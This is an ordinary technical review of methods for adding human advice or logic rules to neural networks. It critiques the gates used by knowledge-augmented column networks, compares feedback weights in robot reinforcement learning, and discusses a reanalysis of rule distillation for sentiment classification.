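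The same arithmetic applies when the labels are right and the rule is wrong. If only 30 per cent of the articles that match a rule really are about type 2, q is again 0.3, and α = 0.3 switches the whole group to the wrong label. The training signal is identical in both cases, so choosing α sensibly requires outside evidence about whether the rule or the labels are more reliable on those articles.

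Advice also affects confidence even when it doesn't change the classification. Suppose the labels are correct and 80 per cent of the articles that cite obesity research are about type 2. Without advice the prediction would settle at 0.8, which is accurate, but with α = 0.5 it settles at 0.9.

### Strong signals and missing ones

The advice gradient is largest where the prediction is farthest from the advised label. This is useful when the rule is right, but a wrong rule pushes hardest against the network's most confident correct predictions.

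Suppose there are two labels, and the advice favors the wrong one, to which the network gives a probability of only 0.01. With α = 0.3, the weighted advice gradient raises the wrong label's logit by 0.297, while the data gradient lowers it by 0.007. The data gradient substantially offsets the advice only after the prediction has got worse, and the two balance when the wrong label's probability reaches 0.3.

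The combined signal differs from the label-only signal, y − p, by α(a − y). This difference is zero when the label and the advice agree, so adding the advice changes nothing for that article. The second gradient has an effect only where the rule contradicts the label or the article has no label.

Proposition 2 limits how advice can help when data are scarce. If the few labels are correct and the rule agrees with them, the rule has no direct benefit on those articles. One exception is when 1 − α also scales the signal from articles that no rule matches, because the matched articles then gain relative weight. Otherwise, any benefit has to come from unlabelled articles or from the gates that Das and colleagues build from the advice gradient.

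Unlabelled articles are a special case because they have no label gradient to oppose the rule's gradient. If the network can distinguish them from the labelled articles, even a tiny α eventually moves the prediction all the way to the advised label, and the size of α affects only how long this takes.

A rule that matches no article leaves its rows in the masks at zero and produces no signal. A misspelled word, a citation pointing the wrong way or a term outside the 500-word vocabulary could cause this. Training would run normally and might still reach a good score, so the matches should be counted first. Counting the matched articles whose label differs from the advised one is also useful, since a rule will change very little if every article it matches already has the advised label.

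### What the two propositions establish

Both propositions describe the direction of the signal at a given moment. Proposition 1 gives the slope of the advice objective at the logits, and Proposition 2 shows how it combines with the slope for the data. Neither proves that training converges, that the final predictions follow the advice, or that predictions for new articles improve. A network with hidden layers can get stuck before it reaches the balance points calculated above. *Knowledge-augmented Column Networks* (Das, Dhami and colleagues, 2019), a short workshop paper, states the same two results without proofs. Odom and colleagues had left a theoretical account of their update to future work.

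Proposition 2 also differs from the method that Das and colleagues tested. Their algorithm uses the advice gradient to scale hidden units, and they write that these gates do not alter the loss. The blended label therefore describes the objective in the proposition, but may not describe the trained network. The difference is greatest at α = 1, where the labels of matched articles would have no influence under Proposition 2. Das and colleagues used this value in their main experiments because they trusted the rules and the rules affected only some articles.

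They also conclude from the propositions that, with incorrect advice, the network still learns the correct distribution "to some extent" from good data. This is fair because the blended target gives the data label a weight of 1 − α, but when α is above 0.5 that weight may be too small to affect the classification. Their other conclusion, that no algorithm can learn the concept if the data and the advice are both noisy, is too strong. If the labels and the advice are each wrong on a random 30 per cent of a group of similar articles, the correct label still gets the most weight on average, as it does with random label errors alone.

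### Weighing human signals against task rewards

Recent reinforcement learning work on robots similarly adds a reward based on human judgement, multiplied by a feedback weight, to the task reward. The task reward usually keeps its full weight, so a feedback weight of 0.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.33 if both rewards are on the same scale.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of paths in a simulated off-road environment. For each pair of paths, a person chose the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, with a weight of 0.2 on the reasons. The signal for the choice again has the form of the advice gradient, which is the actual choice, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted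 probability.

Nayak and colleagues then froze this network and used its output as the human reward. With a feedback weight of 0.2, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent, and the average path shortened slightly. The standard deviations were 4.2 and 5.7 points, so the gain is promising but not large relative to the variation.

Giving human advice more weight does not always help. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used brain recordings to estimate the probability that a person watching a robot had noticed an error. They subtracted this probability from 0.5 to get the human reward, then used that reward to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles.

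| Feedback weight | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm succeeded less often than without feedback, though it also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplifies errors in reading the brain signals and makes the arm too cautious. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, so the order of the middle weights is unreliable. The brain signals came from an existing dataset of 12 people watching another robot, not the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues report no run with shuffled feedback, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the signals' content.

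A much higher weight worked best in a closely related experiment. Kim (2025), in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the highest returns at 0.7. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same result. In Kim's thesis, the success rate late in training was 0.39 with brain feedback, zero with a reward based only on success and collisions, and 0.54 with a detailed hand-made reward.

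The thesis calculated the human reward differently, as 1 minus the probability of an error, and used a shorter training run. Either difference could have changed which weight worked best. When labels and advice are both probabilities, a threshold such as 0.5 has a fixed meaning, but task rewards and human rewards have no common unit. A weight that works well in one experiment may therefore work poorly in the next.

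The reliability of the advice matters too. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) tests this by attaching a level of uncertainty to each piece of advice. A program without advice collected a total reward of 698. Advice about every situation from an all-knowing source raised this to 9,900 with no uncertainty, 7,974 at an uncertainty of 0.4 and 1,503 at 0.8. Advice from a person, with no uncertainty but on only 5 per cent of situations, raised it to 8,051.

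## Using the advice gradient to scale hidden units

Adding the advice gradient to the data gradient is equivalent to training on a blended label. Das and colleagues instead tested a method that converts the advice gradient into gates, which scale the hidden values of the articles that a rule matches. They built the method on the column network, a design for linked data that Pham, Tran and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Column Networks for Collective Classification*.

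### Column networks

A column network classifies linked items together rather than one at a time. Every article has its own stack of hidden layers, called a mini-column, and all the mini-columns use the same weights. At each layer, an article's new hidden values depend on its own values from the layer before and on the average of its neighbours' values:

$$c_i^t = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j^{t-1}, \qquad h_i^t = g\left(W_t h_i^{t-1} + \frac{V_t c_i^t}{z} + b_t\right)$$

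Here $h_i^t$ is the list of hidden values for article i at layer t (at layer 0, its word features). N(i) is the set of its neighbours, and c, called the context, is the average of their hidden values. W and V are weights, b is a list of constants, and z is a fixed number that keeps the context from growing too large. The function g is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the data contain several types of link, each type has its own average and V.

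Information travels one link further with every layer. If an article cites a paper that cites an obesity study, information from that study reaches the article at the second layer. With ten layers, an article's final values can depend on articles ten links away.

Such deep stacks are hard to train, so Pham and colleagues used highway layers, which mix each layer's new values with the old ones in proportions s and 1 − s. The network learns a separate gate s, between 0 and 1, for each hidden unit from the data. The paper writes this gate as α₁, which is unrelated to the trade-off weight. They also reused the same weights in every layer, so that extra depth adds no parameters. For training in small batches, they held the neighbours' values constant during each update and refreshed them afterwards. On a dataset of software delays, this made training about six times faster but lowered performance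 by 0.7 points.

On the diabetes articles, the column network had a micro-F1 score of 89.8. When every item has exactly one label, this score equals the percentage of correct answers. The same network without citations scored 87.9. All the citations together therefore added only about two points, which leaves little room for a rule that works through citations, unless labels are scarce. (Pham and colleagues describe the third class as experimental diabetes, while Das and colleagues describe it as neither type.)

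### Masks and gates

Das and colleagues call their version the knowledge-augmented column network (K-CLN). Besides the label mask already described, it fills in two masks before training. The entity mask has a row for each article and a column for each word feature, or 9.9 million entries for the diabetes data. The context mask has a row and a column for each article, or 389 million entries, of which at most 44,338 can be 1 because a rule can only mark existing citations.

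Training then runs as follows:

1. Set every gate to 1, so that the first epoch is the same as in an ordinary column network.
2. Train for one epoch with the current gates.
3. Compute the predictions and store the advice gradient for each matched article.
4. Turn the stored gradients into gates for the next epoch, and repeat from step 2 until training converges.

With gates, the formula for the hidden values becomes

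$$h_i^t = g\left(\Gamma_i^{(W)}\, W_t h_i^{t-1} + \Gamma_i^{(c)}\,\frac{V_t c_i^t}{z} + b_t\right), \qquad \Gamma = \exp(\alpha \times \text{advice gradient} \times \text{mask})$$

One gate scales the contribution of the article's own hidden values, and the other scales the context. If no rule matches an article, the mask is 0, so the exponent is 0, the gate is 1, and the formula is unchanged. For a matched article, the gate depends on how far the predicted probability of the preferred label is from 1.

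| Probability of the preferred label | Advice gradient | Gate at α = 0.5 | Gate at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.49 | 2.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

The gate approaches 1 as the network's output comes to satisfy the rule. Since the advice gradient lies between −1 and 1, every gate lies between exp(−α) and exp(α). This range is 0.61 to 1.65 at α = 0.5, and 0.37 to 2.72 at α = 1.

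Those limits apply to a single layer, but the formula uses the same gate in all ten. In a simplified network with no constants or neighbours, the effects multiply, so a gate of 1.49 makes the last hidden values about 55 times as large. Highway layers would reduce this effect because they carry part of each layer's values forward unchanged, but the K-CLN formula omits them, and Das and colleagues do not say whether their program kept them.

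The gates lag one epoch behind because Keras, the software library used by Das and colleagues, gives a hidden layer no easy access to the network's final predictions. Das and colleagues save the predictions at the end of each epoch and feed the gates back in as extra inputs. The gates stay constant within an epoch, much like the neighbours' values in Pham and colleagues' small batches. With 24 per cent of the diabetes articles and batches of 32, the network would go through about 148 updates before the gates changed. Many gates would be out of date early in training, when predictions change quickly.

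### Which way a gate pushes

Das and colleagues reason that a positive advice gradient gives a gate above 1, which increases the contribution of the matched values, and that a negative gradient reduces that contribution. But increasing a contribution favours the preferred label only if the contribution already favoured that label.

A model with one weight w, one input x and no constant shows the problem. Its logit is wx, and the logistic function turns this into the probability of the preferred label. If that probability is 0.2, the logit is −1.39. Because this is the rule's preferred label, the gate is 1.49 at α = 0.5. Multiplying the logit by the gate gives −2.07, which lowers the probability to 0.11.

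| Probability without the gate | Gate at α = 0.5 | Probability with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

So the gate worsens predictions that contradict the rule and slightly improves those that already match it. The lower probability also makes the next gate larger. If the weight did not change, the probability would settle at about 0.10 after a few epochs.

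This case is deliberately simpler than a column network, where the gate does not scale the constants, the hidden values contain evidence for several labels at once, and the ReLU removes some of that evidence. But a column network still has the sign problem. If it has learned that obesity citations count towards type 2 but gives them too little weight, a larger context term should help. If it has learned from mislabelled examples that the same citations count towards type 1, a larger term makes the error worse, even though correcting such systematic errors was the main reason for giving advice.

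It is also unclear which number goes into the gate, because the advice gradient has one entry per label, while the gate in the formula is a single factor for the whole article. If the gate uses the preferred label's entry, which is 1 − p and never negative, it can't be below 1. Right and wrong rules would then both amplify the hidden units, differing only in how much. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. At α = 0.5, a rule for the correct label gives a gate of 1.22, and a rule for the wrong label gives 1.42.

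With two labels, a network may have a single output, the probability of the label coded as 1. Suppose the network gives a debate post a probability of 0.8 of being "for", and a rule favors "against". If "for" is coded as 1, the advice gradient is 0 − 0.8 and the gate is 0.67. If "against" is coded as 1, the gradient is 1 − 0.2 and the gate is 1.49. The same rule therefore scales the same post's hidden values down or up depending on an arbitrary choice of coding.

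A gate below 1 doesn't solve the sign problem either. In the one-weight model at a probability of 0.2, a rule against the label gives a gate of 0.90 and raises the probability to 0.22. Whenever the probability is below 0.5, rules for and against the label both move it in the wrong direction.

The 2021 version of the paper calls the gates "akin to attention mechanisms". In attention, a network learns how much weight to give each of its inputs. Pham and colleagues had suggested extending their own design with attention by replacing the plain average of neighbours with a weighted one. The weights would add up to one, so giving an obesity study more weight would leave less for the other cited articles.

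The gates that Das and colleagues use differ in that the network does not learn them and the formula applies them to the context after averaging. If an article cites ten others and only one is about obesity, the gate scales up the average of all ten. The context mask marks individual citations, so the formula could include a gate inside the average, but it does not. Where both gates apply to an article, they have the same value, so they do not change the balance between the article's own values and its neighbours'.

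### How a gate changes learning

A gate also affects training because backpropagation passes through it. In the one-weight model, the weight changes by the product of the step size, the signal, the gate and the input.

Suppose the data label agrees with the rule and the probability is 0.2 without the gate, so the signal is 0.80. The gate lowers the probability to 0.11, which raises the signal to 0.89, and then scales that signal up to 1.32. The weight moves about 66 per cent further in the right direction, and the gate also multiplies the effect of that change on the logit. A gate that makes the immediate prediction worse can therefore speed up learning, provided the label is right.

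The gate can also speed up learning against the advice. Suppose the preferred label has probability 0.6, but the data has the other label. Without the gate, the signal is −0.60. With the gate, the probability is 0.62 and the scaled signal is −0.76, so the weight moves away from the advised label about a quarter faster than it would without advice.

Where training stops matters more in the end than how fast it gets there. With or without a gate, the data signal is zero when the prediction equals the average label. Training compensates for the gate by making the weight smaller, by a third if the gate is 1.5. For the mislabelled studies of teenagers, a blended label at α = 0.3 was enough to put type 2 ahead. But in a gated one-weight model trained only on those studies, the prediction for type 2 settles at 0.30 for any α, the same as without the rule.

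Gates can have a lasting effect in more ways in larger networks. All articles share the same weights, so the network cannot shrink a weight for the matched articles without changing it for the rest. Gates above 1 also tend to give matched articles more influence on those shared weights, and training may stop before the weights have fully compensated for the gates. But these effects are all indirect, and none reliably favours the preferred label.

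When the data gradient is zero, multiplying it by a gate leaves it at zero. The boosting method that preceded K-CLN avoids this problem because its advice term still points towards the preferred label.

### Gaps in the description

Das and colleagues write that training multiplies the original loss by 1 − α and uses α to compute the gates. They report their main results at α = 1. Taken literally, this removes the original loss, and because the gates add no loss of their own, the networks would have had nothing to train on. The networks did learn, so the implementation must have differed from this description.

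The factor 1 − α may have applied only to matched articles, in which case their labels would have no influence and nothing would replace them as a target. It seems more likely that the data loss kept its full weight throughout, which fits the paper's remark that the gates "do not alter the loss".

For α below 1, the factor might not have mattered much anyway. Pham and colleagues trained with Adam or RMSprop, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by 0.8 or by 0.2 leaves the steps nearly the same. If K-CLN used the same algorithms, as its otherwise unchanged settings suggest, a uniform factor of 1 − α would not have shifted the balance from data to advice in the way Proposition 2 describes.

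The published algorithm also starts with all weights at zero, which would stop a ReLU network from learning anything from its inputs. Every hidden value is zero, so the weights into the logits never change, and because those weights are also zero, no gradient reaches the layers below. Only the output biases can learn, so the network ends up predicting how common each label is. A gate cannot help, because the hidden values it multiplies are zero. The implementation probably used ordinary random starting weights.

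A smaller question is how the entity mask works beyond the input. It marks word features, which exist only at the input, but the formula applies gates at every layer, even after 40 hidden units have replaced the 500 words. In the obesity rule, "fat" and "obese" appear in the cited article, but the preferred label belongs to the citing one, and Das and colleagues do not say which article's values the mask scales.

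They also do not explain how to set the gates for test articles. The masks cover the whole collection, so the program could compute gates for test articles without their labels. If it did, the rules changed the test predictions directly, and part of any gain came from applying the rules at test time rather than from better training. If it reset the gates to 1, the network made its test predictions under different conditions from those in training. The difference would be small for articles where prediction and rule agree, though even a gate of 1.05 compounds to 1.65 over ten layers in the simplified network above.

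Keeping the gates on at test time would risk leakage. When rules conflict, the advised label is the article's own label from the data, which for a test article is the correct answer. The rule about disaster tweets needs similar care because it depends on what the same user's other tweets are about. Das and colleagues do not mention safeguards for either case. Keeping the gates on would also make it possible to change α after training, as some later methods allow for their rules.

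Pham and colleagues published their code. Das and colleagues give no link to theirs, which might have settled most of these questions.

### Results on four datasets

Das and colleagues tested K-CLN on four collections of linked texts.

| Dataset | Items | Links | Features | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes articles (PubMed) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | Type 1, type 2, neither |
| Corporate messages | 3,119 | about 1,000,000 | 750 | Information, action, dialogue |
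| Online debate posts | 6,662 | about 25,000 | 500 | For, against |
| Disaster tweets | 8,000 | 35,000 | 504 | Relevant, not relevant |

The links in the last three connect items with the same source, author, discussion thread or location. The corporate messages have about 320 links each, so each context averages over hundreds of messages and carries little information about any single one. Some features of the tweets are confidence scores, apparently from the people who labelled the tweets. These scores could reveal part of the answer, though they would help networks both with and without advice.

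Das and colleagues wrote four simple rules for the diabetes articles, the longest of which was the obesity rule, and six for the debates. They wrote them "via simple inspection and understanding of the domains", without help from physicians, and reasonably expect that real experts would do better. But inspecting the domains may have included inspecting the data, in which case the advice was less independent of the labels than they assume elsewhere.

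The experiments used 40 per cent of each dataset for testing and between 3 and 48 per cent for training. The smallest training samples contained about 590 diabetes articles, 240 tweets, 200 debate posts and 94 corporate messages. Every result is an average over five runs. The only comparison is with the same column network without advice.

The first experiment tracked both networks' scores as they trained on 24 per cent of the data. On the diabetes articles and the disaster tweets, both ended with the same score, but K-CLN reached it in fewer epochs. On the corporate messages and the debates, K-CLN was faster and finished with a higher score.

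The second experiment varied the sample size. K-CLN did better at every size on the diabetes articles and the tweets. On the corporate messages, its micro-F1 was higher with small samples, but the difference disappeared as the samples grew. On macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, the two networks scored similarly except with very small samples. Das and colleagues suggest that the rules helped with some classes and did not apply to others.

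The versions of the paper report different results for the debates. The preprint and the 2021 conference paper report that K-CLN did better on both measures, and the conference paper adds that it did so at all sample sizes. In the workshop version, Das and colleagues report that K-CLN did better only with samples below about 35 per cent of the data.

The results for the diabetes articles also seem to conflict. The two networks converged to the same score with 24 per cent of the data, yet K-CLN supposedly led at every sample size. Both can be true if the runs in the second experiment ended before the plain network had converged. The lead would then be another sign of faster learning, and a longer run might remove it.

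The size of these gains is hard to judge because the papers present the results as curves without a table of scores. Das and colleagues call the performance with little data "statistically superior" but name no test. Faster learning is the most consistent finding, and the one-weight model also predicts it when rule and label agree. But gates above 1 can speed up learning whatever the rule is, so faster learning does not show that the network learned the rules.

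### More rules and wrong rules

In one of two further experiments on the debates, Das and colleagues varied the number of correct rules, starting from zero (the plain network). Using more than the six rules of the main experiments helped with small samples, but not significantly. They explain that they had added the most important rules first. This makes the effect of the number of rules hard to judge, since the later rules may have contributed little because they were weaker, because they matched the same posts as earlier rules, or because more gates do not help.

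In the other experiment, Das and colleagues tested wrong advice by changing the preferred labels in the debate rules to labels they believed to be incorrect. They trained with α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Performance deteriorated at the higher values but not at 0.2 and 0.4, where they report that it was even better with some sample sizes. They conclude that K-CLN handles wrong advice well when α is at most 0.5. They also report similar behaviour on the other datasets, but show no results for them.

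This is the best evidence that the content of the rules matters. The altered rules matched the same posts as the originals and differed only in their preferred labels. At α = 1, the original rules improved on the plain network, at least with small samples, while the altered ones did harm.

But changing the preferred label may also have changed whether the gate scaled hidden values up or down. The debates have two labels, so with a single output the original and altered rules give gates on opposite sides of 1. At α = 1, for a post with a probability of 0.3 of being "for", a rule that prefers "for" gives a gate of 2.01 and a rule that prefers "against" gives 0.74. Scaling hidden values down would slow learning on the affected posts even if the rule were correct. Repeating the experiment with the label coding reversed would have shown whether this affected the results.

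Das and colleagues see the result as support for their theory. Under Proposition 2, wrong advice changes the classification of consistently labelled posts only when α is above 0.5, which fits the curves. The curves also fit a simpler explanation, that advice of any quality has a limited effect on each layer because every gate lies between 0.82 and 1.22 at α = 0.2. The improvement with wrong advice at some sample sizes may just be variation between runs, or scaling the hidden values of some posts may help regardless of which labels the rules specify.

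### What the experiments did not compare

The most obvious missing comparison is with simple relabelling, which puts Proposition 2 into practice by training a plain column network on blended labels, without gates. Relabelling uses the same rules and matches, is much easier to program and has a known balance point. If it had done as well as K-CLN, the gates would have been unnecessary. Another simple alternative would be to give the plain network an extra input, such as "cites obesity research", and let it learn from the data what that implies.

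Das and colleagues also report no controls for the content of the rules. They could have moved each rule's gates to randomly chosen articles, or given all matched articles a constant gate of, say, 1.3. Since the clearest result concerns speed, a plain network with a larger step size would also have been informative. They do not report how many items each rule matched or how often its preferred label was correct, so readers cannot tell the most the rules could have contributed.

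The K-CLN paper mentions two other designs that combine information from neighbours, GraphSAGE and graph convolutional networks, but tests neither. It also leaves out existing methods for handling label noise. Those methods model the noise explicitly, which the paper argues is impossible when the noise is systematic. That would be a good reason to exclude them if the experiments had contained known systematic noise, as the boosting experiments by Odom and colleagues did. The K-CLN experiments use existing datasets with unknown label errors, so they test learning from scarce data but provide little evidence about systematic noise.

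### Later work

Few people seem to have used K-CLN. Eindhoven University of Technology's record of the 2021 paper by Das and colleagues lists one citation in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The paper proposes extending the idea to other deep networks, larger datasets and other kinds of advice, and tracking how reliable each adviser is.

Later research on advice has addressed other questions, such as when to ask for it. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program queries an expert when it is very uncertain, instead of relying on rules written before training.

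Sriraam Natarajan, who worked on both the boosting method and K-CLN, later helped to develop an approach without gates. *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (Karanam, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses models that represent the joint probabilities of many variables and can calculate exact answers from them. An expert gives a condition together with a probability. In the paper's running example, a medical expert might say that women with certain risk factors have a 30 per cent chance of developing diabetes during pregnancy. This lets the expert state a degree of confidence, which K-CLN's preference rules do not allow.

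Training begins with the model that fits the data best, then adds a penalty for departing from the expert's probabilities. The penalty's weight grows each round until the model satisfies the advice or a set number of rounds has passed. Karanam and colleagues limit the rounds because expert advice may be inconsistent or incompatible with the model's structure, in which case no solution satisfies it completely. Unlike a gate, the penalty reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the expert's.

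## Teaching rules through a second network's predictions

A gate on a hidden unit can push a prediction the wrong way, because the unit may carry evidence for any label. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016), published three years before K-CLN, avoids this problem by correcting the output probabilities, each of which belongs to a known label.

At each training step, the method computes a version of the network's predictions that fits the rules better, then trains the network partly on the labels and partly on this corrected version. The network is the student and the corrected version is the teacher. Training a student to imitate a teacher is usually called distillation. Here the teacher uses the student's weights and adds the rules, so it is not trained separately.

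### A rule with degrees of truth

Their main example is classifying the sentiment of film reviews. In a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the acting is fine, but the plot is a mess", clause B usually determines the overall sentiment, so the rule is that the whole sentence should have the same sentiment as clause B.

The student gives only a probability that clause B is positive, so the rule needs truth values between 0 and 1. In the soft logic that Hu and colleagues use, "not A" has the truth value 1 − A, and "A or B" has the value A + B, capped at 1. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is 1 − A + B, again capped at 1.

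The rule has two halves. If the sentence is positive, clause B should be positive, and if clause B is positive, the sentence should be too. Let b be the student's probability that clause B is positive. For the label "positive", the first half has the value b and the second has the value 1. For "negative", the values are 1 and 1 − b. Hu and colleagues average the two halves:

$$r(\text{positive}) = \frac{1+b}{2}, \qquad r(\text{negative}) = \frac{2-b}{2}$$

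Suppose the student gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.6 of being positive, but gives clause B only 0.2. The rule then has a truth value of 0.6 if the sentence is labeled positive and 0.9 if it is labeled negative.

### The nearest prediction that respects the rule

The teacher should follow the rule while staying close to the student. Hu and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, the problem for a single rule comes down to minimising

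$$\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;+\; C\lambda \sum_y q(y)\,\big(1-r(y)\big)$$

The first sum is the KL divergence and the second is the expected violation of the rule. C sets the overall strength of the rules, and λ is the confidence in this rule. The approach comes from posterior regularization, an earlier method that constrains a model's average predictions instead of its weights.

Setting the slope for each q(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, gives a formula for the teacher:

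$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,\exp\!\big(-C\lambda\,(1-r(y))\big)$$

*Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation for several rules, where each rule adds one such factor. Hu and colleagues set C to 6 and λ to 1, which gives the following for the example.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Truth of the rule | 0.60 | 0.90 |
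| Factor | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Student times factor | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| Teacher, after rescaling to a sum of one | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The factors are gates on the output probabilities. Each label has its own factor, so the correction always favours the label that fits the rule better.

The correction adds 6(b − 0.5) to the log-odds, so it can shift the log-odds by at most 3 in either direction. If the student gives the sentence a 0.96 probability of being positive, the teacher still classifies it as positive even when clause B is certainly negative. Hu and colleagues mention a stricter way of combining the two halves, and Chen and colleagues use truth values of that form, b and 1 − b. The stricter form doubles the shift, so the teacher in the earlier example would give 0.04 instead of 0.20. For a rule without exceptions, λ is infinite and the forbidden label gets a probability of zero.

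The teacher's accuracy depends on how well the student classifies clause B. If the student classifies "the plot is a riot" as negative, the teacher pushes the prediction for a favourable review towards "negative".

### A target that moves

The student's loss is (1 − α) times the cross-entropy with the label plus α times the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. Hu and colleagues write π for the weight α. As with the advice gradient, this is equivalent to training on one blended label, but here the advised part of the label changes whenever the student does.

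The table below compares the two kinds of advice for an "A but B" sentence that is labelled positive although clause B looks negative. It gives the probability of "positive" at which the training signal reaches zero. These values are simple calculations, not results from the paper. They hold b at 0.2, although in practice the same weights produce b, so it can change during training.

| α | Fixed advised label "negative" | Moving teacher |
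|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

A moving teacher is weaker at every α because it partly follows the student as the student follows the label. When α is below about 0.17, the label fully determines the result and the rule has no effect. The rule changes the classification only when α is above 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a fixed label.

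On unlabelled sentences, there is no label loss to counteract the teacher. The teacher's prediction is always somewhat more negative than the student's, so even though the target at each step is moderate, the student's prediction keeps falling until it reaches zero, as it would with a fixed label. This may be part of why Hu and colleagues found it crucial to apply both parts of the loss to the same labelled sentences.

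α starts near zero, because the teacher's predictions are poor as long as the student's are, and rises as 1 − 0.95^t. If t counts epochs, α is 0.05 after one epoch, 0.40 after ten and just over 0.5 after fourteen. A run that stops early may therefore end before the teacher's predictions have much weight.

### The original results

Hu and colleagues tested the rule mainly on SST2, which has 6,920 film-review sentences for training and 1,821 for testing. The training data also include labels for phrases within the sentences. The student was a small convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters over short windows of words.

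Accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the rule, 88.8 for the student and 89.3 for the teacher. The teacher's figure comes from applying the formula once more to the trained student's test predictions. The three figures were 81.3, 81.6 and 81.7 on a second set of film reviews, and 84.3, 85.0 and 85.3 on customer reviews of products.

Other ways of using the same rule did worse on SST2. Feeding the network only clause B gave 87.3 per cent, penalising the difference between its predictions for the sentence and for clause B gave 87.5, and applying the formula to an ordinary trained network gave 87.9. The student beat 87.9 without using the rule at test time, so Hu and colleagues concluded that distillation had transferred the rule into the weights effectively.

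The rule also seemed to help more when labels were scarce. The teacher outperformed the plain network by 2.6 points with 5 per cent of the training sentences and by 2.0 points with 30 per cent.

### One hundred random seeds

These differences are small compared with the effect of chance. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, trained the plain network 100 times on sentence labels, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. Accuracy ranged from 83.5 to 87.2 per cent, a spread more than twice the student's reported gain.

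They then ran Hu and colleagues' published code, again with 100 seeds, and averaged the results. In the table, "Rule at prediction" means applying the teacher formula to the trained network's predictions.

| Method | Reported in 2016 | Average of 100 seeds | "But" sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation (student) | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Rule at prediction | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
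| Both (teacher) | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Almost all the gain came from applying the rule at prediction time. That step alone produced a net gain of about 20 correct predictions on the 1,821 test sentences. The net gain on the 210 "but" sentences was also about 20, so the improvement occurred where the rule applies. Distillation alone added about five correct predictions, four of them on "but" sentences. When the network already used the rule at prediction time, distillation raised overall accuracy by 0.04 points and lowered accuracy on "but" sentences by 0.43 points.

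In a further comparison using only sentence labels, Krishna and colleagues found that applying the rule at prediction time had a statistically significant effect, but distillation did not.

The distance between student and teacher is more direct evidence than accuracy of whether the rule is in the student's weights. If the student had absorbed the rule, applying the formula again would change its predictions very little. Krishna and colleagues measured the average KL divergence from student to teacher on "but" sentences and found 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 after distillation, so distillation left the student nearly as far from the rule as before. For comparison, the example above, where the formula moves 0.60 to 0.20, has a divergence of 0.34.

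A network with better inputs came closer to following the rule without being given it. Krishna and colleagues replaced the fixed list of numbers for each word with ELMo, a language model whose numbers for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. When the network was trained only on sentence labels, this change raised its accuracy from 85.98 to 88.89 per cent overall and from 78.69 to 86.51 per cent on "but" sentences. The divergence from the teacher fell to 0.13. Adding the rule at prediction time then raised overall accuracy only to 88.96 per cent, which was not a significant change. However, ELMo had already learned from millions of sentences, so this is also a comparison between a rule and a very large amount of extra text.

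Krishna and colleagues also asked nine people to rate each test sentence that contained "but" or a negation. Many sentences were ambiguous. For example, the ratings for "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" averaged exactly halfway between negative and positive. The rule helped most on ambiguous sentences and lowered average accuracy on those where the raters clearly agreed. This makes sense for a rule that is only generally true, since it overrides the student's prediction even when the rest of the sentence is clear.

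### Replies and replications

Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020) agree with the reanalysis in *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*. They kept only clause B of the input, an approach that had gained Hu and colleagues just 0.1 points, but here it outperformed distillation on the "but" sentences of both film-review sets, scoring 88.7 per cent against 82.9 on SST2 and 76.7 against 75.1 on the other.

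On customer reviews, the same rule lowered accuracy on "but" sentences, from 73.1 per cent for the plain network to 72.4 with distillation and 69.2 with only clause B. The margins of error were 4 to 6 points, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that a person who writes "the battery is poor, but the case looks nice" may still be unhappy with the phone. Gupta and colleagues object that distillation fixes a rule in the weights, so changing the rule requires retraining the network.

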